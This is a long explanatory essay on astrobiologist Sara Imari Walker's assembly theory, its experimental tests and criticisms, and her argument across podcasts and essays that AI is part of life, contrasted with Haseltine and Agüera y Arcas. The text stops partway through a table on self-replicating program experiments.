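# Sara Imari Walker's talks and interviews on AI and the nature of life

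## Walker's theory of life and where she has spoken about AI

Sara Imari Walker is a theoretical physicist and astrobiologist at Arizona State University who studies how life begins. With the chemist Lee Cronin of the University of Glasgow and other colleagues, she has developed assembly theory, which measures how much selection an object needed to exist. Her book *Life as No One Knows It* (2024) presents the theory to general readers. In talks and interviews, she also applies it beyond chemistry, to satellites, societies and computers, and she bases her views on artificial intelligence on it, including her view that AI is part of life.

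### Where she has spoken

Most of the record consists of podcasts, and AI gets very uneven attention in them.

- 2018: two biologists, Art Woods and Marty Martin, interviewed her at a conference in Biddeford, Maine, for Big Biology's *Information, Aliens, and the Origin of Life*. A full transcript exists. The episode notes promise that "the robots will take over, but it's going to be OK", which is the programme's summary of her view.
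- January 2020: the physicist Sean Carroll was the host of Mindscape Podcast's *Sara Imari Walker on Information and the Origin of Life*, also with a full transcript. They talk about whether life could exist inside a computer, and much less about AI as such.
- 2 July 2024: she gave a lecture in London, "Recursive Worlds", for the think tank Antikythera, which published a full transcript. The date comes from Antikythera's own events listing. Her subject was technology on a planetary scale, with a passing mention of language models.
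- Summer 2024: her third conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has a transcript, came out shortly before the book did.
- After the book's release: Neil deGrasse Tyson and the comedian Chuck Nice talked to her in New York for StarTalk's *The Origins of Life with Sara Imari Walker*. The transcript is complete but has no speaker labels. AI takes up one short passage.
- 1 April 2025: the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco hosted her talk, Walker's *An Informational Theory of Life* (2025), and offers a video with a written summary. The remark about AI in that summary is the foundation's, not hers.
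- 13 May 2025: The Jim Rutt Show's *Sara Walker on the Physics of Life's Emergence* (2025) is her most technical interview of the group. The rough transcript, The Jim Rutt Show's *Sara Walker on Life as No One Knows It*, carries a warning that neither side has revised it. AI barely comes up.
- 2025: Spencer Bailey, in *Sara Imari Walker on Making Sense of Life, the Universe, and Ourselves*, interviewed her in Aspen, Colorado, for the podcast Time Sensitive. The transcript includes an exchange on technology and AI.
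- September 2025 and March 2026: she gave interviews to The Generalist, a technology publication, and to Wes Roth, who runs a YouTube channel about AI.

The Foresight Institute's *Unraveling Life's Beginnings with the Cosmic Perspective*, an undated podcast, also lists AI among its topics.

### The definition she rejects

Walker objects to nearly every word of a common definition of life in astrobiology, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Carroll traced that wording to a NASA panel.

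Walker finds "self-sustaining" too narrow as a criterion for life. Viruses depend on a host, as does one of her favourite examples, a parasite that lives in an ant's brain and steers the ant. She told StarTalk that laboratory experiments in chemical evolution don't sustain themselves either, because they need a graduate student to move the molecules between tubes. She also finds "Darwinian" too narrow. Microbes pass genes to their neighbours as well as their offspring, and early life may have evolved mostly in this collective way. Cultures evolve too, and not necessarily by Darwin's mechanism.

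The word "chemical" bothers Walker most. She told the Mindscape Podcast that chemistry is the scale of physical reality at which life emerges, and that people confuse this with what life is. She counts multicellular organisms and technological civilizations as life, and describing their chemistry leaves out most of what they do.

She also dislikes definitions that apply to individuals. Most bees in a colony cannot reproduce alone, yet everyone considers them alive. This objection looks weaker than the others, since the definition refers to a "system", and its defenders can reply that the system is the colony or the population. Walker would probably be happy with that reply, because she too wants a unit larger than the organism. The serious disagreement is over the word "chemical", because without it technology is much harder to exclude.

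More fundamentally, she thinks it is too early to ask for a definition of life. Before anyone knew about atoms, people could accurately describe water as a clear liquid, but nobody could have said what it was. She wants the equivalent of atomic theory for life.

### Information and lineages

Walker holds that the common feature of all life is that information organizes matter. Her standard example since at least 2018 has been artificial satellites. Earth has one natural moon and thousands of artificial satellites. The laws of physics also allow artificial satellites around Mars, but they appear only where somebody has worked out gravitation and engineering, which on Earth took billions of years of evolution. Knowledge therefore affected what physically happened.

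Walker uses "information" to mean something like a cause that can pass from one physical medium to another. This differs somewhat from its meaning in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which deals with how far a signal reduces a receiver's uncertainty. When she reads out the brand name on a water bottle, the same word passes from the bottle to her head, then to a microphone, then to a listener's computer. An electron's charge can't be transferred between media in this way.

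For years Walker had a research programme more than a theory. In 2018 she told Big Biology that nobody had any idea what the right theory would look like. When Carroll asked in 2020 whether thinking about information had already helped to explain how life begins, she called that an aspiration.

She calls the unit that carries the information a lineage, a chain of objects that could each exist only because earlier ones did. A cell replaces its atoms throughout its life, so the thing that persists must be the pattern. Her collaborator Michael Lachmann likes to give his age as 3.8 billion years, because living things have been rebuilding the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, for that long. In a passage from her book that she read aloud to Bailey, she calls people and whole species "temporary aggregates of information" and includes her coffee cup and keyboard in the lineage.

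### Assembly index and copy number

Assembly theory turns this picture into two measurable quantities. It deals with objects, which *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025) describes as finite, distinguishable, decomposable and persistent in time. The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when parts already made can be reused.

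For example, the word BANANA has an assembly index of four if single letters are the basic parts. The first join makes BA, the second makes NA, the third combines them into BANA, and the fourth adds NA again to make BANANA. Adding one letter at a time, without reusing NA, takes five joins. The saving is small here, but it is much larger in a long object with many repeated parts.

In lectures, Walker explains the assembly index with a Lego model of Hogwarts castle. If someone smashes the model on a table and shakes the table, a few bricks may click together, but the castle won't re-form. Someone rebuilding it by hand can join two pieces at a time and reuse any section already made. The index is the number of steps in the shortest way to do this. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and in the Antikythera lecture Walker gave an index of 21 for ATP, the molecule that cells use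 to carry energy.

Each extra step multiplies the number of things one could have built instead. Her favourite example is Taxol, a cancer drug that trees make. She says that if you made one molecule of every possible structure with Taxol's chemical formula and gave each a cubic centimetre, they would fill one and a half universes. She argues that selection explains why Earth has plenty of Taxol but lacks nearly all the other structures.

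A high index alone does not establish selection, because a freak object can be complicated too. Hence the second quantity, copy number, which is how many copies of the object are found. Edison tried many designs for a light bulb. The world now contains billions of the one that worked and hardly any of the failures. Jim Rutt offered a neat test of the point: he could evolve a long DNA sequence in software and pay a company to synthesize one molecule of it, which would have a huge index and prove nothing about a living population. The group's assembly equation, published in *Nature* in 2023, combines the two quantities:

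A = Σ eᵃ (n − 1) / N

Here a is the assembly index of each kind of object, n is its copy number and N is the total number of objects. Because of the term n − 1, an object found only once adds nothing, however complicated it is. The exponential reflects how fast the number of alternatives grows as a increases.

The index also gives meaning to her phrase "size in time." She regards an object's construction history as a physical property of the object, like its mass.

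In lectures, she makes one claim that is stronger than those in the published work. She says that standard physics gives the Lego castle a tiny chance of forming by accident, whereas in assembly theory the chance is zero. The central experimental paper says only that complex molecules are "very unlikely" to form without life, which is enough for its argument.

### The experiment

That paper is *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021). Cronin led the work and Walker is a co-author. The team began by modelling how molecules would form by pure chance. They represented this as a tree whose root is a supply of chemical bonds and whose branches are the molecules that random joining could make, with some joins far likelier than others. They generated three million such trees and looked up the most probable path at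 each length. Somewhere between 15 and 20 steps, the chance of reaching a given molecule fell to about one in 10²³, or roughly one molecule in a mole of material, which is too little for any instrument to detect.

Next, to measure the index in a real sample, they used a tandem mass spectrometer, which selects one kind of molecule, breaks it up and records the fragments as peaks. A molecule with many different parts should give more peaks than a repetitive one. For more than 100 molecules whose index they had already calculated, the correlation between the number of peaks and the index was 0.89. Researchers can therefore estimate the index of an unknown molecule without working out its structure.

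They then tested mixtures: *E. coli* extracts, yeast cultures, peptides from urine, laboratory "prebiotic soups", inorganic and dead material, and blinded samples. Walker told StarTalk that NASA supplied the blinded samples and included a piece of the Murchison meteorite, which is full of complicated organic chemistry that no organism produced. The method still classed it as non-living. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) reports that molecules with an index above 15, in more than 10,000 copies, came only from life.

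The copy-number condition caused some confusion at first because the experimenters had hardly mentioned it. According to *Metrology of Complexity* (2026), they didn't need to, because a mass spectrometer detects a molecule only if it is already abundant.

The index assumes the easiest conceivable route to a molecule and ignores reaction conditions, so a molecule that is hard to make may still score low. Marshall and colleagues designed the test this way, accepting that it will miss some life in exchange for few false alarms. A false alarm would therefore be the most damaging evidence a critic could produce.

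### Minerals and compression

Hazen, Burns and colleagues report in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024) that some molecules with high assembly indices form without any organism. Heteropolyanions are tightly bonded clusters of metal and oxygen atoms that form in water and later become part of a crystal. Hazen's group calculated an index of 20 for the cluster in the rare mineral ewingite and 21 for one in ilmajokite. Walker's figure for ATP is also 21.

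Marshall's group used a quick algorithm that tends to overestimate the count by a step or two. With the exact method, both clusters drop to 18, but the threshold also drops, to perhaps 13 or 14, so the minerals still exceed it. The minerals' rarity does little to defend the threshold, because even a speck of ewingite holds vastly more than 10,000 clusters. The case against the threshold is weaker because Hazen's group calculated these values from known crystal structures rather than measuring them in a spectrometer, and for some minerals assumed that the cluster existed in solution beforehand.

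Walker's spoken remarks answer this only partly. She told StarTalk that 15 held for one set of chemical bonds and that the number might be different on a planet with other geochemistry. She told Rutt that minerals need separate treatment. Defects fall at random in a natural crystal, she said, while engineers place them precisely in a silicon chip and repeat the pattern, and the measure detects the difference. But this applies to whole crystals, which Hazen and colleagues had deliberately left out. So 15 does not seem to be a universal mark of life, though it may still work for the organic molecules on which the Glasgow laboratory tested it.

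The other main criticism is that the index is nothing new. A file compression program looks for repeated stretches, stores each one once and points back to it, which is very close to how the index treats the second NA in BANANA. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues make this criticism in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (2024); their co-author Hector Zenil works on measures of complexity. In an earlier version (2022), they ran standard compression and coding measures on the same data. They reported that those measures behaved like the assembly index and separated living from non-living samples better than it did. They also called the choice of samples "cherry-picked".

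On The Jim Rutt Show, Walker replied that the critics have misread the purpose of the assembly index. She argued that most complexity measures depend on how somebody chose to encode the data, whereas the assembly index came out of thinking about what a mass spectrometer does and is meant to capture the least causation an object needs. With a different measure, she said, the rest of the theory would no longer be coherent. She added that copy number lets the theory distinguish complex objects from random ones, which many measures from computer science cannot do.

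That is a reasonable defence of what the index means, but it does not answer the empirical complaint. If an ordinary compression measure sorts the same samples at least as well, the experiment supports the broad idea that life makes complicated things in bulk, but gives no special support to assembly theory's explanation of why it does.

### Newer work

Since then, the research has mostly concerned instruments. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to infer the index directly from spectra, with planetary missions in mind. They recommended careful calibration and standard instrument settings. *Searching for Life-As-We-Don't-Know-It* (2026) proposes adapting the theory to the atmospheres of planets around other stars.

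*Elemental Stoichiometry as an Ecological Biosignature with Applications to Life Detection* (2026) reports that nearly all the molecules planetary missions could detect fall below the threshold of 15, so a probe could fly past a living world without recording any above it.

The published threshold is for molecules, so the more important gap for Walker's wider claims is outside chemistry. She told Rutt in 2025 that her group was still building a general theory of where the threshold lies in any material, including human language and algorithms. She called the case of atmospheres on planets around other stars "pretty well worked out."

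### "Life" and "alive"

Walker distinguishes "life" from "alive". She told the Mindscape Podcast that in an essay for the magazine Aeon, she and Lachmann used "life" for everything that needs an evolutionary process to create it, including microphones, tables and chalkboards, and "alive" for the things that actively construct such objects. She had already made this distinction in 2018, when she told Big Biology that people get mad at her for calling a screwdriver life. Viruses, the usual hard case, are life under this definition because they belong to the evolutionary process, whether or not they count as alive.

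Walker doesn't always distinguish "alive" from "life". In London she told the audience to choose either word for objects beyond the threshold. In Aspen she said that the deeper a chain of objects making other objects gets, the more alive it is. This differs from testing whether an object builds anything, which would make a bacterium alive but not a screwdriver. Judged by the depth of the history behind it, a screwdriver ranks far above a bacterium, because it needed bacteria, then animals, then people with workshops.

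## Why she counts AI as part of life

When Walker says that AI is life, she is using the wider of her two words. The fullest statement of her reasons is Walker's *AI Is Life*, an essay that Noema magazine published in 2023. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Complex objects never appear spontaneously. They arise only along lineages, through evolution and selection.
2. Human technology could not exist without humans, and humans could not exist without earlier life.
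3. So technology belongs to the same lineage as every organism on Earth, which goes back about 3.8 billion years.
4. AI is technology.
5. "Life" means everything that only evolution and selection can produce.
6. So AI is life.

Walker's argument depends on her definition of life. Without it, someone could accept her earlier points and still say that AI is only a product of life, like a bird's nest. She defends the definition by arguing that narrower ones fail, including the NASA panel's. A rule that living things must consume energy, for example, would count fire as alive. She proposes looking at lineages instead of individuals. On this view, a raven and ChatGPT are alike because both depend on earlier life. Ravens needed dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers, and ChatGPT needed one branch of the apes to develop language.

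Walker sees continuity between biology and technology because technology could not exist if we didn't. AI therefore doesn't have to resemble people to count as life, and it doesn't matter how clever a system is or how well it converses. A chess program from the 1970s counts on the same terms as ChatGPT. Walker told Bailey that she doesn't mean "AI is life" in the usual sense, and that she doesn't think anyone is building human-like intelligence.

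Walker counted AI as part of life well before chatbots became famous. In 2018, the hosts of Big Biology asked whether her ideas applied to designing AI and avoiding big problems with it. She answered that all life has ever done is build "increasingly sophisticated informational architectures", and that AI continues the process. She added that if our descendants turn out to be robots, we will have created them, so "they're still part of our lineage."

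### Ribosomes, wings and phones

Walker broadens the meaning of "technology" as well as "life". In the Noema essay, she defines technology as the application of knowledge that makes new things possible, and knowledge as information selected over time. The definition doesn't mention humans, and her examples include wings and the photosystems, the protein complexes that plants and cyanobacteria use to harvest light. She told Bailey that the ribosome was one of the planet's earliest technologies, because early life had to invent a reliable way to store coded information and turn it into proteins.

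Sight is her most developed example. Single cells evolved receptors for light, and animals later evolved eyes. Humans then built microscopes and telescopes, and now use algorithms to interpret the data these instruments collect. AI is the latest of these developments, each of which needed the ones before it.

Unlike natural selection, people design their tools on purpose. Walker grants that human selection is more directed and much more efficient than natural selection, but suggests that the physics may differ only in degree. Her own remarks in 2018 make this harder to accept, because they seem to describe a new kind of process, the kind that produces AI. She told Big Biology that for most of its history life had widened its possibilities by recording the past, whereas humans can imagine things that never existed, such as Jules Verne's rockets, and then sometimes build them.

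When Bailey asked about the smartphone, she called the iPhone "definitely a biosignature", or sign of life. Anyone who found one on Mars would conclude that a human or an alien had made it, rather than the planet's geochemistry. Few people would disagree, but a sign of life need not itself be life, just as a fossil footprint is not an animal. She again needs her definition of life to count the phone as life.

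### The technosphere

In the Antikythera lecture, Walker called the technosphere both the largest object in time that we know of in the universe and the newest. She admits that this sounds paradoxical. The two claims are consistent because size in time measures construction history, and the newest layer contains all the earlier ones.

In the same lecture, Walker used language models as an example of how history limits what can come later. Transistors became the basis of many later technologies, and she expects language models to do the same while ruling out other things people might have built. That is plausible, though it would be true of any invention that catches on.

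In the Noema essay, Walker suggests that "thinking" technologies may be the next major transition in evolution, this time on the scale of the planet, with "a biosphere becoming a technosphere". The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described earlier transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms, and linked each to a new way of storing and passing on information. Walker counts language models as planetary because they are trained on language from all over the world. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), which adopts her lineage argument, adds that the role of a technosphere is to expand the biosphere, not to replace it.

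She ended the lecture by speculating that if the technosphere really is a living structure, it will eventually reproduce, and there will be many copies of our biosphere. She thinks we would first have to understand how life originated. However, this prediction doesn't follow from her theory. In the essay, she says that replication, like metabolism, is not universal to life, so a living technosphere might never replicate.

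### Is AI alive?

In 2018, Art Woods, a host of Big Biology, asked Walker how soon people would consider AI to be alive. "I already think they are," she said. His co-host Marty Martin objected that a screwdriver must then be alive. Walker replied that a screwdriver is life but not alive, because it isn't doing anything.

The transcript attributes that reply to Woods, almost certainly by mistake. Walker had used the screwdriver example half an hour earlier. The next line, a new question for her, is also marked with Woods's initials, so he would have had to answer Martin and then question Walker in consecutive turns.

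In the interview where she first brought up the screwdriver, she also named a computer as a thing that is life. Something must therefore make AI different from the machine it runs on, and the difference seems to be activity. She said in the same interview that alive things use internalized information to construct other things. A file of model weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, does nothing while it sits on a disk, so it belongs with the screwdriver. The same weights come much closer to meeting this test for being alive when they run as a program that writes working software. But a factory robot with a stored program meets it nearly as easily, which suggests that the test is rather loose.

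In Noema, Walker defines being alive more strictly, as "the active implementation of the dynamics of evolution and selection". Her example of something that is life without being alive is a dead cat. A model answering a question doesn't obviously evolve. Evolution happens in a larger system, where companies train many variants and keep the ones that work, and customers choose among those. Under this definition, it is more natural to call the whole system of people and machines alive, and the model a working part of it.

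By 2024 she was talking in much this way. In quotations collected by organism.earth, she says she doesn't like thinking of our technologies as a separate species, that societies are also alive, and that humans and technology are evolving together. This view also fits her 2018 warning that you can't draw a boundary around a thing and call it alive. But if this is her view, her answer "I already think they are" was careless, because it draws such a boundary around AI systems.

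### Screwdrivers and missing numbers

Walker's category of life also includes screwdrivers and coffee cups, so placing AI in it reveals little about AI in particular. If a language model is life only in the sense that a pencil is, calling it life doesn't show whether it has goals or can suffer.

In the essay, Walker draws an analogy with motion. Physicists who study how things move ignore colour, texture and age. Ignoring these let Newton explain the motion of the Moon and of a falling object with the same law. She hopes to unify biology and technology in a similar way. But astronomers could also use Newton's law to predict where the Moon would be next month. To match that, Walker's theory would need to predict something about AI that nobody could work out without the theory, and in her remarks so far she mostly redescribes AI.

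In principle, the theory could distinguish a language model from a screwdriver, because it quantifies construction history and the model should have far more of it. That would require computing an assembly index for an AI system, which nobody appears to have done. The threshold of about 15 comes from organic molecules. In June 2026, Walker's group wrote in *Assembly Spaces* that crystals and atmospheres still lack an experimentally validated threshold, and that for most other materials and media the frameworks and tests "have yet to be developed". The technological applications they cite concern the design of organizations and a machine that synthesizes chemicals. A few months earlier, in *Metrology of Complexity*, Walker described even minerals and polymers as a frontier.

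One obstacle is the size of a large language model, which has billions of weights. The group tested its exact program on random strings from a four-letter alphabet. Once the strings reached 54 characters, half of the calculations failed to finish within 100 seconds.

Faster methods give only upper and lower bounds on the assembly index, and Walker's group borrowed them from file compression. Critics call the index mere compression, and *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) places it in the Lempel-Ziv family, the kind used in ZIP files. Walker's group denies that the index is the same as Lempel-Ziv compression, but the group's lower bound comes from a Lempel-Ziv method. Applied to a set of model weights, these methods would mainly measure how well the file compresses. An untrained network full of random numbers compresses badly, so it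 would probably score as high as a trained one.

It is also unclear what would count as a step in a neural network. In a molecule, each joining step adds chemical bonds, and the group insists that steps reflect how things are physically made in the medium concerned. Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts a huge number of values until the network performs better, rather than joining parts together.

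### Her best reply

Walker's best reply is that a threshold should exist in any medium. In the Antikythera lecture, she said the theory predicts one for language and computer programs as well as chemistry. *The Physics of Causation* (Cronin and Walker, 2026) offers a proof.

They imagine a sample of N objects in which every object can turn into b new kinds of object at each step, and nothing favours one kind over another. The possibilities multiply, so the expected number of copies of any particular object after d steps shrinks to N/(1 + b)ᵈ⁺¹. Suppose an instrument needs at least M copies to register anything. Setting the expected number equal to M and solving for the number of steps gives the highest index that anyone should observe without selection:

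a_max = ⌊ln(N/M) / ln(1 + b)⌋ − 1

The half-brackets mean rounding down. With 10²⁰ molecules, a detection limit of 10,000 copies and b = 12, the result is 13. Cronin and Walker chose b to match the upper limit of 13 that experimenters had found in non-living samples, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The limit rises slowly. They put it at about 71 even with as many molecules as there are atoms in the observable universe and a detector that needs only one copy.

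The proof gives a decent reason to expect some threshold for software too, but finding it would require a value of b for software, which nobody has estimated. A threshold would show only whether selection produced an object, which nobody doubts in ChatGPT's case. The dispute is over whether something that comes from life is therefore life. Cronin and Walker describe objects beyond the threshold as "either alive or the product of life", and a critic could accept that description of AI while still denying that AI is life.

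They respond better to the screwdriver complaint, using the example of a pencil. A pencil seems simple, but it can exist only because of a technological infrastructure that spans several continents. A language model likewise depends on chip factories, power stations and centuries of writing. If the subject is that larger structure, it isn't silly to include pencils and screwdrivers, which are small, visible parts of it. But this doesn't give AI a special place in the category.

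### Haseltine's different route

In September 2026 Noema published another essay with a similar conclusion, *A New Form Of Life* by William Haseltine, a former Harvard Medical School professor who has founded several biotechnology companies. Haseltine (2026) argues that AI is alive "by any working definition that draws on biology rather than philosophy or religion".

He defines life by four properties: reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. He says AI systems have all four. He answers the objection that they depend on people for hardware and electricity by arguing that all life depends on something. A virus's genome does nothing on its own, but inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to copy it. Humans need the Earth in the same way, and machine intelligence needs data centres.

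Walker would agree about dependence, but she distrusts checklists. She told Big Biology that if a real theory of life exists, properties such as metabolism and reproduction will probably turn out to be consequences of it. Haseltine's checklist has the clear advantage of excluding screwdrivers, so applying it to AI produces a claim that could turn out to be false. That claim is weakest on reproduction, because engineers usually decide when to copy a model, which variants to train and which to keep, whereas a viral genome directs its own copying. "Any working definition" is also too strong, because the NASA panel's definition requires a chemical system, which rules out software.

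Haseltine thinks people are creating a second form of life, while Walker thinks AI extends the only one we know. He calls its emergence an inevitable result of the fundamental laws of the universe, and starts his account with gravity and the strong nuclear force. Walker complained to Bailey about how often she hears the word "inevitable". In her theory, most possible objects never exist, and which ones do depends on what already exists and on people's choices.

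## Agency, computation and machine minds

Walker uses "agency" to mean the power of an existing thing to cause other things that would not otherwise exist. Agency in this sense doesn't obviously require a mind. She told Bailey that "existing actually gives you causal agency", because only things that exist now can build what comes next. She considers the future open for the same reason, although history limits what anyone can build.

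Her usual example is Earth's artificial satellites. In the Antikythera lecture, she contrasted them with the two moons of Mars, which she described as captured asteroids. A planet can gain a moon or two by accident, but people who understand gravitation can launch satellites repeatedly. In The Conversation's *Will we ever have a fundamental theory of life and consciousness?* (2023), she said that nobody could have predicted this from Newton's laws of motion, even though those laws allow it.

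Along with the satellites, she cited oganesson, element 118, which as far as anyone knows exists only where physicists make it. It is a poor example of her other requirement, abundance, because laboratories have produced only a handful of atoms, although she said people can make it in relatively high abundance.

Walker concludes from such cases that the universe is neither deterministic nor entirely random. She calls it "undetermined" and says that living things build determinism into it. For instance, satellites appear reliably once a civilization knows how to launch them.

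The satellite example doesn't establish this. Even in a fully deterministic universe, there would be no satellites without people who had first learned about gravitation, so agency in her sense is compatible with a fixed future. She also overstated the contrast when she told Bailey that the universe is deterministic under current physics. Quantum mechanics, on its most common interpretations, gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement. Her more distinctive claim is that the range of possible things grows as new objects come into existence. Her sharpest disagreement with a host was over whether that requires new physics.

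### The dispute with Sean Carroll

On the Mindscape Podcast, Carroll asked whether computer simulations could replace or supplement chemistry experiments on the origin of life. Walker answered that simulated reality differs from physical reality, and that since nobody knows the physics of life, people have to do the experiments. Carroll objected that we do know the Standard Model of particle physics and how atoms behave, but Walker said that was not enough.

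When asked, Walker confirmed that she thought the Standard Model could not explain life. She said it works very well at its own scale, but other kinds of physics probably emerge over longer distances and times, and the physics of information belongs at those larger scales.

Carroll then introduced the philosopher Mark Bedau's distinction between weak and strong emergence. A higher-level property is weakly emergent if a computer simulation of the microscopic laws would reproduce it, and strongly emergent if no such simulation could. The temperature of a gas is weakly emergent, because it follows from the motion of the molecules. Carroll said he believed only in weak emergence. Walker replied that she was "a big believer in strong emergence."

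Part of her reason was that the Standard Model is "an equation written down by humans". Carroll replied that all the other equations were too. Walker agreed, and said that people try to reduce biology to physics even though physics itself emerges from biology. She described a loop in which evolution produced people, who wrote the Standard Model and then used it to build detectors that probe the smallest scales of reality. She thinks some physics describes that loop, but that current physics leaves it out, much as it has difficulty including the observer. Carroll suggested the word "recursion" for this and moved on to where information comes from, with their disagreement unresolved.

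This fails as an argument for strong emergence. That people wrote an equation tells us how it came to be known, not whether it leaves anything out. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, applied to Newton himself. If Carroll is right, a big enough simulation of particles could eventually contain simulated physicists writing down the Standard Model, without any extra law. Carroll's quick reply also has some force, since people wrote assembly theory too.

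Walker added that mathematics may work so well in physics because it is the kind of information that copies most faithfully between people and machines. That would help explain why physicists agree on what an equation means, but not why the equation correctly predicts an eclipse.

### Causes above the level of atoms

She had made a better case two years earlier, talking to Big Biology about top-down causation, the idea that higher-level patterns affect what the parts of a system do. The usual objection is that particles already obey their own laws, which leaves no room for an extra force from above. Walker replied that an organism responds to a few features of its surroundings and ignores the rest, and those features become causes of what it does next. She doesn't mean that a thing pushes its own atoms around. A driver stops at a red light whatever the exact arrangement of atoms in the lamp.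 Walker calls these features information, and says there is nothing mystical about it.

This explains the satellites well. The law of gravitation can be stored in a book, a brain or a guidance computer and contribute to the same launch. A list of the atoms in each would not show what the three have in common. Walker also proposed that we can recognize a new level of organization when a system's large-scale properties become more predictive of what its small parts do. She said she had once shown in a toy model that such a transition can happen.

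But Carroll could accept all of this. Weak emergence allows for high-level causes and explanations, and adds only that a complete simulation would reproduce them. To show strong emergence, Walker needs a case in which correctly applying the known laws to every particle gives a wrong prediction about a living thing. The satellites are not such a case, because the argument that Newton's laws alone don't predict them leaves out the particles that make up the engineers.

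### Life in a computer

Later in the Mindscape interview, Carroll asked whether we could be living in a simulation. "Potentially," said Walker, but she thinks the question misleads people. It depends on the assumption that any physical system can carry out any computation equally well, whereas she suspects that some systems can do computations that others can't. A simulated universe would also have to run on something, and would show traces of whatever that was. From that perspective, she said, she was "not sure life can exist in a computer".

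Moments later she said that a simulation of life "would probably still be life". The two remarks conflict less than they seem to, because in the second she was using her wide sense of "life", in which a simulation counts as life just as a table or a microphone does. Her doubt seems to be about whether anything inside the simulation could be alive.

Carroll suggested that life in a computer wouldn't be manipulating matter. Walker partly agreed. She said that a running program does move electrons around, but that what we see of the simulation is a "flat projection", so far removed from the hardware that it masks the actual physics.

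This is a sensible warning about evidence, because a simulated cell contains only the physics that a programmer put in, which makes it a bad place to look for a missing law. The warning is a weaker reason to doubt that a computer could host life, because transistors are as physical as molecules. Walker gave Carroll no example of a computation that chemistry can do and silicon can't. Computer scientists don't know of one either, assuming the computer has enough time and memory.

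In London in 2024, Walker spoke favourably of the idea that computation might be somewhat fundamental to life, and wanted a deeper structure that unites computation with matter. In August 2025 she told Bailey, "I don't think the universe is computational," and said that assembly theory is very much not a computational theory. She said she had a lot to say about why, but didn't explain. Perhaps she thinks computation is something evolved matter does, rather than what the universe is made of, which would reconcile the two statements.

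She also spoke of "chemical brains" in the conversation with Bailey, after he asked where a merger of chemistry and technology might lead. She described Cronin's "chemputer", a machine that automates the making of molecules, which chemists still mostly do by hand. Then she imagined a brain that was "physically instantiated" and had learned the kind of algorithms that people now teach computers. She expected its capabilities to be "much more impressive than what we see now". But silicon chips are also physically instantiated, so that can't be the advantage. She would need to name something that chemistry adds, which she didn't do in that interview.

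### The case for computation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, holds nearly the opposite view. He told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that life arises wherever computation is possible and things evolve that can compute and copy themselves. He considers the details of Earth's biology incidental and sees no difference between synthetic and natural life.

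Agüera y Arcas's argument starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. Von Neumann's design has a tape of instructions, a machine A that builds whatever the tape describes, and a machine B that copies the tape. If the tape describes A and B, the whole system can reproduce. Cells turned out to work in a similar way, with the ribosome as A and the enzyme that copies DNA as B. Agüera y Arcas says that A is a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and concludes that anything that replicates has to be a computer.

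Walker admires the same work but takes a different lesson from it. She told Big Biology that Alan Turing was interested in whether a machine could compute any computable function, while von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build any physical object. To her, the tape matters because it guides construction. A ribosome can in principle make any protein, and she thinks the biosphere is slowly getting closer to being a machine that can build anything.

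Agüera y Arcas's conclusion is too strong in any case. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová constructed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update according to fixed local rules) that can run any computation but can't support any non-trivial self-replication. Its computing heads mark each cell they visit, and a head halts as soon as it enters a cell marked by another, so no information passes between them. Conversely, Langton's loops are patterns that copy themselves without being universal computers.

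He could make the narrower claim that open-ended evolution, as opposed to mere copying, requires a computer, which the loops don't refute. Cotler and colleagues also prove that a stronger kind of universality, the ability to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension in its entirety, does guarantee self-replicators. Walker can take some encouragement from their result, since it makes how a system computes matter as well as what it can compute. But their counterexample is an abstract automaton, so it is no evidence for chemistry over silicon.

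### A soup of programs

Agüera y Arcas has also run experiments with Alakuijala and colleagues. In *Computational Life* (2024), they filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. They used a tiny language, BFF, whose ten instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte and run loops. Instructions and data share the same tape, so a program can overwrite itself or its neighbour. The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result, cuts it in half and puts both halves back, without rewarding programs for anything they do.

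In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The team detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since one full of copies shrinks far more than random bytes do. Takeovers were about as common with random mutation switched off. When the team also fixed in advance which programs would meet, roughly half the runs still ended in a takeover.

That stricter version is deterministic, so it is relevant to a complaint Walker made in London. She said that standard physics, with its initial state and fixed laws, has to put all the design in the universe into the initial state. The starting bytes in this soup do determine everything that follows. But self-copying programs appear even though those bytes are random and it would be odd to call them a design.

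The soup gives less support to the idea that computation alone leads to life. The team also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can express any computation, and no replicator appeared in billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but still none arose. A replicator placed in either soup, however, often took it over.

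In July 2026 the Google group revised its account of BFF. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had concluded that replicators arise mostly through self-modification and interaction between programs. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, with Agüera y Arcas among them, built a detector that runs a program against random neighbours for five generations and checks how much of it survives. They could then record when the first replicator appeared, instead of waiting for a takeover, and compare the soup with plain random sampling:

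| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, with instructions made up to half the total | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the favoured bytes | 94,000 |

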